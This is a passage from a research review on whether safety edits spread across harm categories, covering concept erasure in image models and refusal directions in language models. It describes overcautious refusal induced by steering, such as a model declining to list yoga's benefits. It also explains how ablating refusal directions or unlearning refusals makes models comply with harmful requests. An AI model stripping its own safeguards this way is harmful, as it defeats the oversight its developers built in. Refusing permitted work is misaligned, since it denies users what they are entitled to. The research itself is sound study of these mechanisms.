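The drops across categories partly match the wording of the anchor phrases. Violence and shocking content, which the phrases about violence and gore cover, fell steeply, while harassment and illegal activity, which no phrase mentions, fell least. However, hate and self-harm also fell steeply, although no phrase mentions them. It is unclear how the text encoder handles "no gore". If it ignored the word "no", it would place the phrase closer to gore and weaken the reward for avoiding it.

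The variant with only unsafe anchors is a more direct test. It kept the nudity phrases but dropped the five safe ones, apparently replacing them with a prompt containing only a full stop. NudeNet detected 15 body parts across its I2P pictures, compared with 31 for the main version and 646 for the original model. The variant removed nudity better by this count, but its overall Q16 rate was 33.4%, almost twice that of the main version.

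The counts exaggerate the difference in nudity removal because they include feet, bellies and armpits. If we count only breasts, genitalia and buttocks, the original model had 304 detections, the main version 4 and the variant 3. The two versions therefore removed nudity about equally well, but the average rate in the six non-sexual categories was 19.2% for the main version and 34.3% for the variant, compared with 45.9% for the original model. Without the safe phrases, the apparent spillover was less than half as large.

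The variant's rates for harassment and illegal activity were 2.1 and 0.4 percentage points higher than the original model's. Each category contains only several hundred prompts, so these increases could be chance. But neither rate fell, which shows that a model can lose nearly all its nudity and still produce at least as many flagged pictures in some other categories.

The average non-sexual rate still falls by about a quarter, close to the 26% for ESD at its weakest setting. This is a better candidate for real spillover, but it doesn't establish that the model itself represents nudity and violence along a shared direction, because the reward came from a different model's embeddings. A direction that contrasts nudity with neutral text can include general unsafety, as in the earlier projection example, so the reward may have favoured generally safer pictures even without the safe phrases.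 HPSv2 and Q16 are also both built on CLIP, so the reward and the detector could respond to the same features.

The harmless prompts may also have lowered the rates of both versions by teaching the model to draw plain, orderly pictures of objects. They can't explain the difference between the versions, because both used them. Kumar and colleagues also trained a model on the nudity prompts alone, but they published no table of categories for it. Such a table, with anchors that name only nudity and its absence, would be a much stronger test of their claim.

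The paper's formula moves only unsafe prompts towards the safety direction, but its pseudocode moves every prompt. If the code followed the pseudocode, training also rewarded general wholesomeness on more than 7,000 harmless prompts.

### Removing more nudity does not always reduce other harms

In Kumar and colleagues' table, different methods applied to the same model had quite different effects across categories. ESD-u lowered sexual content by 42%, hate by 39% and harassment by 36%, but violence by only 24%. SafeDiffusion-R1 lowered violence by 63% and harassment by only 33%. If spillover depended mainly on how the original model arranges harms, both methods should have affected roughly the same categories.

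FMN changed most categories very little. It lowered the sexual rate by about one point and slightly raised the violence rate, but it lowered the harassment rate by 12.5 points. NudeNet detected about a third fewer body parts in its pictures, so the method had some effect on nudity. But the large fall in harassment is hard to explain as spillover from removing nudity, because the sexual rate measured with Q16 barely changed.

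Kumar and colleagues do not specify which concepts the older models in this table had erased. Results from a model trained to erase a list of harms directly would provide no evidence about spillover. Comparing the table with ESD's own results doesn't settle which concepts were erased, because Gandikota and colleagues used two detectors and Kumar and colleagues used one.

*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) made a larger comparison, testing ten earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It describes them as nudity elimination methods, but it too leaves the training targets of some unclear, and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) normally suppresses a list of harms. The paper used a version of Q16 that other researchers had trained further on unsafe generated images. The next table gives the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found, the unweighted average Q16 rate across the six non-sexual categories,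 and a CLIP score for how well each model follows ordinary captions (higher is better).

| Method | Body parts detected | Average non-sexual rate | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 810 | 34.3% | 31.33 |
| SafeGen | 405 | 33.4% | 30.85 |
| SA | 271 | 20.3% | 30.71 |
| SLD | 220 | 25.0% | 28.62 |
| CA | 176 | 27.5% | 31.03 |
| ESD | 133 | 21.8% | 29.89 |
| MACE | 117 | 12.3% | 28.85 |
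| RECE | 92 | 23.6% | 30.49 |
| SAFREE | 85 | 28.5% | 30.66 |
| Co-Erasing | 53 | 27.3% | 30.35 |
| DuMo | 45 | 32.6% | 30.59 |

DuMo removed the most nudity of the ten methods but left the average non-sexual rate almost unchanged, and its hate rate rose from 32.5% to 33.3%. MACE left more than twice as many exposed body parts as DuMo but cut the non-sexual rate by almost two thirds. Across the ten methods, the rank correlation between remaining nudity and the non-sexual rate is −0.14, so methods that removed more nudity did not tend to have lower non-sexual rates.

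DuMo's design may explain part of the difference. It redirects the target concept through particular connections inside the U-Net and uses the original model's knowledge to preserve everything else. If such a method can remove nudity without changing the scores for hate and harassment, then spillover depends at least partly on how the model is edited, not only on how it stores these concepts.

General damage to the models fits the comparison somewhat better. Models that followed ordinary captions less well also tended to have lower non-sexual rates (the rank correlation between CLIP score and non-sexual rate was 0.53). The comparison includes only ten methods, so this could be chance, and there are clear exceptions. SA, for example, kept a fairly high CLIP score but had one of the lowest non-sexual rates.

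Han and Li also tested whether the models could still draw people by asking for pictures of 110 celebrities and running a face recogniser on the results. MACE often failed to produce a recognisable person, so its low rates for violence and hate may partly reflect a damaged ability to draw faces and bodies. But Co-Erasing failed in the same way and lowered those rates much less, so this damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

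Their own method, ForceForget, also uses reinforcement learning. Its reward has two parts. The first is a pornography detector's "neutral" score minus twice its "porn" score. The second measures how well the picture matches both a caption of itself with the sexual words removed and the phrase "a photo of person wearing cloth". This second part discourages the model from avoiding the penalty by drawing arbitrary things.

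For the test on all seven categories, Han and Li trained the model against both nudity and violence, so the results are weaker evidence of spillover than they first appear. Hate fell by 71% and illegal activity by 72%, more than the two targets, violence (65%) and sexual content (63%). This is odd, because the targets should have fallen most if the effect weakened with distance from them. The original model's rates were also nearly the same in every category, between 32.5% and 36.5%, which suggests that these scores carry little information about individual harms.

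Neither Han and Li nor the other two teams erased violence alone and then measured nudity, so it is unclear whether the effect is symmetric.

### Harmless concepts suffer most near the target

Benchmarks of harmless concepts avoid some of these problems, because a classifier can recognise a tiger more reliably than it can judge harassment, and researchers can choose concepts at known distances from the target. In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), Amara, Humayun and colleagues introduced EraseBench, which contains more than 100 concepts related in four ways. Some are visually similar, so after erasing "cat" they test animals such as tigers. The others are artists with similar styles, members of the same category, such as goldfish and guppies, and pairs that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon.

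One study applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and used CLIP to check whether each picture showed the requested concept, with at least ten prompts per concept and ten pictures per prompt. For things that look similar to the erased concept, accuracy fell from 85.0% in the original model to between 64.3% and 66.4% with four of the methods. The fifth, UCE, kept accuracy at 82.7% but erased its targets less completely. For artists similar to the erased one, accuracy fell from 69.0% to as low as 22.8%.

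The paired concepts, such as the sun and the moon, are the closest comparison to nudity and violence because they can be linked without looking alike. When one concept in a pair was removed, accuracy on the other fell from 88.5% to 70.7% with MACE and to 57.5% with another method, Receler. Removing a concept can therefore also impair concepts that merely occur with it. If nudity and violence often appear together in the training data, they could be linked in a similar way without any general representation of harm.

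Amara and colleagues also had eleven people each compare 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that nobody had tried to erase. The participants generally preferred the original model's pictures for quality and saw fewer distortions in them, so the damage was not just an artifact of measuring with CLIP.

The team also tried to protect neighbouring concepts by training the model to keep them. When they erased "cat", adding similar animals such as the tiger and panther to the concepts to keep reduced the damage, while adding houses, elephants and boats didn't prevent it. But as they added more similar animals, cats gradually began to reappear. Overlapping representations would produce this trade-off, since the same features help to draw both the target and its neighbours.

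EraseBench tests only related concepts, so it can't show whether distant ones are affected less. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* makes that comparison with SEE, a benchmark of 5,056 prompts that combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red metallic chair". The researchers generated four pictures per prompt for each of six erasure methods. They measured each concept's distance from the target by the cosine similarity of CLIP text embeddings and by the number of attributes that would have to change.

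On both measures, concepts closer to the target lost more. When CLIP judged the pictures, average accuracy on all the concepts the model should have kept fell from 92% to 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 58% with the other five methods. The figures were similar when three other models judged them. These averages include objects with little connection to the target, so the loss probably extended beyond closely related concepts.

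SEE also found that erasing a concept can damage its neighbours yet miss examples of the concept itself. After the researchers erased a general category such as "vehicle", members such as "car" still appeared in more than 80% of cases across six categories. This makes it less plausible that suppression spreads from nudity to violence simply because people classify both as harmful.

*SELECT* suggests that much of the effect on other concepts depends on which concept replaces the target. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, unrelated replacements did the most damage to other concepts but also suppressed the target better. Replacements that overlapped with the target did little damage to other concepts but left more of the target intact. The best compromise was a closely related concept without the target's defining features.

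To find where erasure acts inside the network, the team copied one cross-attention layer at a time from an edited model into the original and measured how much the target concept faded. They did this for 100 artistic styles, 100 celebrities and 100 objects. Celebrities depended on a few layers, while styles and objects depended on many. The broad concept "dog" involved more layers than "corgi". The more layers a concept involved, the more its erasure depended on the choice of replacement. Nudity is also a broad visual concept, so its erasure may be sensitive to the replacement too, though this experiment did not include it.

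Changing the anchors in SafeDiffusion-R1 had a similar result. An anchor defines a direction for the reward, whereas a replacement in SELECT is a concept for the model to imitate, but in both studies, changing what the model moved towards changed how far the effect spread. A test of whether nudity and violence share a representation should therefore try several replacements, including one close to the target, such as the same person in clothes.

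### Losses in composition and in newer models

Erasing nudity can also make a model worse at combining objects, even if it still draws single objects well. GenEval measures this by checking whether images match the objects, numbers, colours and positions specified in the prompts. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the original model's images matched 42.1% of prompts. The share fell to 38.4% after RECE erased nudity, and for prompts with two objects it fell from 39.7% to 27.0%. For single objects it fell only from 97.8% to 94.7%, so a test of single objects alone would have missed most of the loss.

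SafeDiffusion-R1's composition score rose to 47.8%, probably helped by thousands of training prompts similar to those in the test. The version trained without those prompts also improved slightly, to 44.1%. A loss of composition therefore can't explain the main version's lower Q16 rates. However, the main version's pictures of everyday scenes became less like real photographs (FID rose from 37.4 to 52.3). Kumar and colleagues attribute this mainly to training on the model's own pictures.

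More emphasis on general safety could severely weaken a model's ability to follow prompts. When the team replaced the anchors with a larger and more varied set of safe descriptions, the GenEval score fell to 10.8%. Such a model would produce fewer harmful pictures simply because it no longer drew what people asked for.

The same danger appears in a newer model. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on Z-Image, which generates pictures by a related process called flow matching. Many older methods don't fit Z-Image, so the team built an ESD-style version for it. Erasing sexual content with this version lowered the GenEval score from 61.2 to 54.1, and erasing all seven I2P harms lowered it to 14.5. The share of unsafe pictures fell from 12.2% to 1.3%, but the team doesn't count this as successful erasure because the model had largely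 stopped following prompts.

When the team used the same version to erase ten harmless things, including bananas, candles and cats, the GenEval score also collapsed, to 15.2. Erasing many concepts at once evidently damaged the model about as badly whether or not the concepts were harmful.

Their own method, OPSD-Erase, avoids most of this damage. It trains a copy of the model on the partly finished pictures that the copy itself produces, and at each generation step minimises

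½ ‖μ(x, c₁) − μ₀(x, c₂)‖².

Here x is the partly finished picture, μ is the edited model's next step for the harmful prompt c₁, and μ₀ is the original model's next step for a safe version c₂, such as the same person in clothes. For harmless prompts, c₂ equals c₁, so the edited model learns to take the same steps as the original.

After OPSD-Erase removed all seven harms from Z-Image, the unsafe rate was 4.1% and the GenEval score was 55.2. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the unsafe rate fell from 35.6% to 4.0%, and the rate for violence fell from 40.1% to 5.9%. The training gave the harms their own safe replacements, such as peaceful scenes in place of violent ones, so these reductions are not spillover. Zheng and colleagues also trained versions that erased only sexual content, but they scored those only with NudeNet, a nudity detector. It is therefore still untested whether removing nudity from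 Z-Image changes its pictures of violence or hate.

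## Changing refusal directions inside language models

The image models in the previous section produce an image for every prompt, but a chat model can also refuse. Studies of refusal directions test whether a model refuses different kinds of harmful requests through one shared mechanism, even when it represents those harms separately.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues identified a single refusal direction, r, in each model they tested. They computed r as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. The 13 models, which had 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights, normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Ablating r made them refuse far fewer, and adding r made them refuse harmless requests too. With r added, one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

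If a single direction r controls all refusals, changing it for one category should affect the others. A developer who weakened r to stop needless refusals about medicine would also weaken refusals about weapons, and training that strengthened r for hate speech would strengthen it for every other harm.

However, the harmful instructions came from four datasets and covered many harms, so r was an average over categories. If four harms had mutually perpendicular refusal directions, the average would have a cosine of 0.5 with each direction, and ablating it would leave 1 − 0.5² = 75% of each. Averaging alone therefore doesn't easily explain a nearly complete loss of refusal, which suggests that the harms share a substantial component.

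Removing r weakened refusal less in some models. On a different test, with the developers' standing instructions in place, it led to harmful answers for 84.3% of requests in one Qwen model but only 4.4% in the largest Llama-2 model. In a replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), ablation cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Four concern requests that a model can't properly answer because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed its abilities or treat it as a person. Six concern content: hate speech, help with crimes, potentially inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice and two broad collections of harmful requests.

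The remaining direction is labeled "over-refusal." According to the paper's appendix, the team built it by contrasting XSTest's unsafe prompts with its harmless ones, so it is effectively another safety direction.

In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because repeated samples from the same category gave directions with average cosines of about 0.97 or more. The cosines were higher among hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and professional advice, at 0.73 to 0.92, which matters for spillover between harms. Hate speech and crime were the closest pair. Most of the low values involved requests that the model couldn't properly answer.

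Even the middling cosines may overstate the overlap between refusal directions, because Joad and colleagues compared ten of the 11 categories with harmless prompts from the same pool. Suppose the averages for two categories and for the harmless prompts are perpendicular vectors of length 1, called p, q and b. The two refusal directions are then p − b and q − b, and their cosine is 0.5 only because b is subtracted from both.

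Where the team measured the activations adds to this problem. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied activations at a similar point, just before the answer begins, and found that in four models they varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. With so few dimensions, even unrelated directions often overlap. In three of the models, the 95th percentile for cosines expected by chance was between 0.41 and 0.51. Gemma was not one of the four, but a cosine of 0.5 at this point is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

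The cosines between the directions for different harms are more convincing. XSTest has its own harmless prompts, yet its direction had a cosine of 0.72 with the direction for crime and 0.61 with the direction for hate speech.

### Adding a direction

Joad and colleagues steered each model along each direction on 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Without steering, the models refused half of each group. With strong steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of each group for every direction, and Llama and Qwen behaved similarly in most cases. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusals almost unchanged and raised Llama's only to 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of harmless ones.

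Steering a model along different refusal directions can have nearly identical effects, which Joad and colleagues describe as a single control knob. Steering along randomly chosen features had much weaker effects, so the result isn't due to disturbance alone. But strong steering makes directions look more alike than they are. Suppose a model refuses once its activation moves 3 units along some common refusal direction. A 10-unit push along a direction that has a cosine of 0.4 with the common one moves the activation 4 units along it, and a cosine of 0.9 moves it 9 units, so the model refuses in both cases. At a moderate strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. The paper's appendix describes the near-identical effects as the high-strength limit of curves that differ at moderate strengths.

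The directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. When the team steered Gemma along the direction for requests beyond its abilities, it cited its limits in every refusal in a sample of harmful prompts. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it had no body. Most of the safety directions produced refusals that cited harm, law or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often led to refusals on safety grounds.

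These reasons could reflect the prompts' topics, so Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. After they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, steering along the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Four of six such rewritings shifted refusals as intended. The directions therefore seem to depend partly on why the model refuses, which would help explain why the directions for different harms are so close.

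### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into learned components, to explain how different directions could have such similar effects. For each kind of refusal in Gemma, they listed the 1,000 of the 16,384 components that were most often active on refused harmful prompts compared with answered harmless ones. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 components appeared on all 11 lists. Some of the components that appeared on fewer lists corresponded to particular subjects, such as harassment or legal disclaimers.

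On this account, each refusal direction is a different weighted combination of a shared core and some specific features. Two directions can therefore have only a modest cosine similarity and still both increase refusals through the core.

The size of the core is less certain. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that only about 91 components are active at once in a comparable autoencoder for the same model. A list of 1,000 therefore probably includes many that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Those components could appear in all 11 lists without revealing anything about refusal. The autoencoder steering experiments used only ten components per category, and the overlap between categories in those smaller sets would be a better measure.

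The components also do not correspond neatly to harms. Joad and colleagues had a language model label each component from the prompts that activated it most. For crime prompts, the labeling model called one component "Malware and doxxing requests", but on requests beyond the edited model's abilities, the same component seemed to represent translating or transcribing attached media. Editing this component to change how a model handles malware requests could therefore also change how it responds to a missing audio file.

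### Removing a direction

Most of the 11 directions had little effect on refusals when removed individually. If they all worked through the same core, removing any one of them might be expected to weaken refusals in every category. The table gives the percentage of refused prompts, drawn from all 11 categories, that the models no longer refused after ablation. The figures come from the paper's appendix and differ from those in the main text for the XSTest direction.

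| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single categories, lowest to highest | 0.9–91.8% | 14.1–39.8% | 0–14.1% |
| Plain mixes of all categories, averages for two sizes | 27.0–35.0% | 29.6–37.9% | 43.3–45.8% |
| Filtered mixes of all categories, average | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
| A selected set of prompts from one safety dataset | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| Direction presented as "mixed" in the main text | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

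Joad and colleagues take the last row as evidence of a shared core, because a direction mixed from all categories seems to generalise where single-category directions fail. The appendix supports this less clearly. Qwen's 87.1% comes from a direction built from one safety dataset, without mixing categories. The figures for Llama and Gemma are the best results from five filtered mixes. Unfiltered mixes reversed less than half of refusals on average.

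Mixing categories was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. Another direction from the same safety dataset reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, compared with 75.8% for the selected set. How the team built a direction evidently mattered more than how many categories it included.

In Gemma, removing the direction for professional advice reversed no refusals, not even refusals of the advice requests in the test pool. This result is therefore not evidence that refusals of advice are separate from other refusals. A fair test of spillover would first find a direction whose removal reverses refusals in its own category, then measure the effect on other categories.

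The Llama results have another weakness. According to their appendix table, the test prompts were ones that Qwen had refused, so some of the apparent reversals may be on prompts Llama would have answered anyway.

The poor transfer seems to conflict with another result in the paper, that ablating "a single safety-derived refusal direction" nearly eliminates safety refusals. After that ablation, Gemma went from refusing every test prompt about hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics to refusing none. It still refused 6% of advice requests and 34% to 45% of requests that it couldn't properly answer. Yet in the transfer experiment, Gemma's direction for general safety reversed only 1.8% of refusals.

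The two results can both be true if they concern different directions. The paper doesn't identify the safety direction used in the successful experiment, but the one from the selected set of safety prompts fits well. In Gemma, it reversed 95.7% of refusals in the seven content-related categories and 25% in the other four. If this is the right match, one direction accounted for most of Gemma's refusals of several different harms, which is strong evidence that those refusals share a mechanism. The mechanism also extended, more weakly, to refusals unrelated to harm.

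Partial overlap between directions can explain why adding a direction had a much more uniform effect than removing one. If a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the common refusal direction, adding it strongly enough will trigger a refusal. Ablating it removes only 25% of the common part, and increasing the strength can't remove more. Experiments that only add directions will tend to make refusals look more unified than experiments that remove them.

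### Cones and independent directions

A model may have more than one refusal direction, even if one is very effective. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions using gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They looked for directions that increased refusals when added and reduced refusals of harmful requests when ablated, while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged.

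The search found whole regions of such directions, which the paper calls concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with each λ at least 0 and not all of them 0,

where the b's are perpendicular directions. Every model tested in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families had cones of up to five dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions inside the cone worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

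Perpendicular directions can still interact in later layers, as the earlier section on shared directions explained. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let x be the activation at some layer, and let x₋ₐ and x₋ᵦ be the activations at the same layer after ablating directions a and b. The directions are independent if, at every layer considered,

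cos(x, a) = cos(x₋ᵦ, a) and cos(x, b) = cos(x₋ₐ, b).

Researchers trained pairs of directions so that removing either one would leave the other's strength in the activations roughly unchanged. They found several directions that, even under this condition, weakened refusals much more than random ones did. In one Gemma model, removing more of these directions together weakened refusals further, which suggests that they capture partly different mechanisms.

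The result counts against a single refusal switch, but it does not show that each harm has its own. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions on the same target answers and refusals, and none was specific to hate speech, violence or any other category. A model could have four independent mechanisms for refusing and use all four for every harm. The work does show that the low cosine similarities in Joad and colleagues' table can't establish that two kinds of refusal are separate. To establish that, researchers would have to remove the direction for one kind and track the direction for the other through the rest of the network.

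Ablating the difference-in-means direction also had a side effect outside refusal. It lowered one Gemma model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Ablating a direction from the new search lowered the score only to 56.7, so part of the damage came from how the team found the first direction and was avoidable.

### Refusals for reasons other than harm

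Khindkar and Povarova tested selectivity more directly in Gemma-2-9B. They compared harmful requests with requests about the model itself, such as those asking it to reveal its hidden instructions. The refusal directions for the two kinds of request had a cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 75°. They then removed autoencoder features that matched each direction and counted refusals.

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
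|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those matching the harm direction | 55% | 100% |
| Those matching the self-reference direction | 100% → 95% | 100% → 35% |

Each intervention mostly affected its own target, which would be unexpected if a single switch controlled all refusals. But the fall to 35% exaggerates how much behaviour changed, because it came from a rule that only matched phrases. When a language model judged the answers, it classed 90% as refusals or evasions even after the intervention. Formal refusals had fallen from 65% to 40% of answers, while evasions had risen from 35% to 50%. The average change in how far the model complied was small enough to be due to chance.

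The selectivity also depended on where in the network the team intervened. In layers near the end, removing harm features also made the model comply more with questions about itself. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that these later layers produce the language of refusal regardless of the reason for refusing. Each ablation test used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, and questions about hidden instructions are not a harm like violence or hate. The study therefore shows that some kinds of refusal can be partly separate, but not whether refusals of two different harms can be.

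Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled more carefully for the wording of prompts. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts on the same topic. One prompt asked for something the model couldn't know, such as a fact about an invented person, and another asked for something unsafe, such as a real person's private details. The other two were harmless, answerable counterparts to these. They studied three models and a version of each that they had trained further to refuse both the unknowable and the unsafe requests.

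The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. The team also split each direction into a common part and a specific part. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, out of 1. This length is not additional evidence for a shared mechanism, because it follows from the cosine c by the formula √((1 + c)/2), which gives 0.71 even for two perpendicular directions.

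Son and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell refused prompts from answerable ones by their activations. Probes trained on safety refusals were correct 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals, about as often as on safety refusals. Probes trained on knowledge refusals were correct only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

This asymmetry fits the idea that safety refusals rely mainly on a general signal, while knowledge refusals also have a strong signal of their own. A simpler explanation is that the invented names in the prompts may be so easy to detect that a probe trained on them learns little else. The figures measure what a classifier can detect in the activations, not how an intervention changes behaviour. Adding either direction generally increased refusals of answerable prompts, but the effect was large in the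 further-trained Llama model and small in the Gemma one.

According to the paper, a common mechanism first triggers refusal, and the model's last layers then specify the reason. Khindkar and Povarova found nearly the reverse, with selective effects in the middle of the network and more overlap near the end. The studies may not contradict each other, because one measured directions and the other removed features. But it is still unclear where an edit would have to act to change only one kind of refusal.

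### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A direction found by contrasting harmful prompts that a model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers mixes harmfulness with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

Zhao and colleagues found one direction that indicates whether the model treats a request as harmful and another that produces refusals. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgement of whether the request was harmful. Even without steering, a model could internally treat a request as harmless and still refuse it.

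Harms can therefore be linked through a model's representation of harmfulness or through its refusal mechanism. If a model uses one representation of harmfulness for both nudity and violence, making it represent nudity as more harmful may do the same for violence. If the two share only a refusal mechanism, making the model refuse nudity more readily may also increase refusals of violence without changing its representation of violence. Refusals of violence may rise in either case, so counting them can't distinguish between the two.

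Asking the model whether a request is harmful can be an unreliable way to learn its judgement. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of its researchers noted that a steered model sometimes declined to answer this question. Measuring the harmfulness direction directly avoids this problem.

Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its internal representation of harm. If fine-tuning in one domain weakens refusals in others, the model may therefore still represent requests in those other domains as harmful. That representation could then serve as a separate safeguard. In their tests, a detector built on it performed about as well as a dedicated safety classifier, or better.

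Reblitz-Richardson's results support a similar separation between refusal and moral judgement in OLMo-3. The directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10, well within the range expected by chance. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero but barely changed the moral judgement score (0.73 against 0.75).

Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests to find out what the decision to refuse depends on. As the swap included more of the model's moral representation, its moral judgements followed the swapped content more closely, but refusals changed no further once the swap included a single direction for harm. This suggests that OLMo-3's refusals depend largely on a general signal of harm, and that much of what the model represents about why something is wrong doesn't affect them. Spillover would be easy in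 such a model, because anything that raised the signal for one category could trigger the same refusals as any other harm.

In the same study, Llama's refusals depended on broader moral content, and the results for Qwen were unclear. Spillover could therefore be narrower in Llama than in OLMo-3, even after identical training. However, Reblitz-Richardson did not compare individual harms.

*HARC* (2026) also reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and introduces a fine-tuning method that ties them together to make models harder to manipulate. If the method works as intended, changing how harmful a model represents one category to be should more reliably change its refusals. Any spillover into how the model represents other harms would then be more likely to affect what it refuses.

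## Training language models on one category of refusal or bias

Developers usually change refusals by further training, not by ablation. A company building a medical assistant might want its model to answer medical questions the original refuses, but keep its other refusals. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a change stays within its domain. They trained Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B to stop refusing in one domain and measured the effect in seven.

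### Removing refusals in one domain

The method, which the team calls refusal unlearning, needs no harmful answers. The team gave the model prompts from the target domain, collected its refusals, and trained it to make those refusals less likely. For a prompt x and a refusal y, the training minimises the average of

−(2/β) log σ(−β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]).

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the edited and original models give to the refusal, β is a constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). With ρ = π/π₀, the strength of the push against a refusal is 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β). This equals 1 at the start of training and falls as the refusal becomes less likely. With β = 1, it is 0.18 once the refusal is ten times less likely than under the original model.

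The formula penalises refusals without specifying what should replace them, and this caused a problem with Qwen. After the team trained small adapters on safety prompts, the model answered "Should I step in front of a truck?" with Python code that imported a nonexistent safety adviser. The team then retrained all of Qwen's weights for the safety experiment but kept the adapters for cybersecurity.

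For cybersecurity, the team used 620 refused prompts for Mistral and 700 for Qwen, all from one benchmark. For safety, it used 637 prompts that GPT-3.5 had classified as concerning physical safety. A judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then counted refusals and deflections in five of the seven domains. In the other two, bias and toxicity, it checked for biased or toxic answers instead, because good answers there often explain that the question can't be answered, and the refusal rubric missed many of them. The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers for bias and toxicity and the percentage of refusals for the other domains.

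| Domain | Mistral, original | Cybersecurity unlearned | Safety unlearned | Qwen, original | Cybersecurity unlearned | Safety unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 36.6 | 98 | 91 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35 | 24.6 | 7 |
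| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 32 | 32 | 25 |
| Harmless prompts | 42 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 47 | 10.5 |

The cybersecurity intervention had fairly limited effects on other categories. Mistral lost 91% of its cybersecurity refusals and about a third of its safety refusals, but its bias score hardly changed. Qwen's largest loss outside cybersecurity was about 10 points, on sensitive content (nudity, violence and gore).

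The safety intervention had much larger effects outside its target domain. In Mistral, it removed 61% of safety refusals but 85% of cybersecurity refusals. The gradient formula from the section on shared directions allows this if the cybersecurity outputs are more sensitive to the same weights. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals may also have been easier to remove, since it refused only 67% of those prompts before the intervention. Toxicity barely changed in Mistral.

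The changes spread in a similar pattern when the team fine-tuned both models in the ordinary way, on answers written by models without safety training, so these results don't depend on the unusual training formula. After fine-tuning on safety prompts, Mistral refused 17% of cybersecurity requests and had a bias score of 45.

### A general drop in refusing

The two interventions differ in the variety of their prompts as well as their subject. The cybersecurity prompts cover two kinds of attack and come from a single benchmark, which also supplied the test prompts, so a model could learn to comply with requests of that form and change little else. The safety prompts come from several benchmarks and are much more varied, ranging from a request for nail-bomb instructions to "Should I put a fork in a wall socket?", where the original model's "refusal" was a sensible warning. Penalising such varied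 responses could teach a model to avoid declining or warning in general.

After safety unlearning, Qwen refused 80% fewer harmless prompts, close to the 81% fall in its safety refusals. It had evidently become less likely to refuse anything that looked risky, which fits a shared refusal mechanism better than a link between particular harms. In Mistral, refusals of harmless prompts fell by only 18%, so a general drop in refusals explains much less of the 85% fall in cybersecurity refusals.

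These prompts come from XSTest and are designed to look harmful, so a model that responded less to signs of harm would also refuse fewer of them. A better control would be refusals unrelated to harm, such as when the model is asked a question it can't answer. The starting refusal rates of 42% and 51.5% are also surprisingly high, which may be partly because the judge was instructed to count a harmless answer to a harmful question as a refusal.

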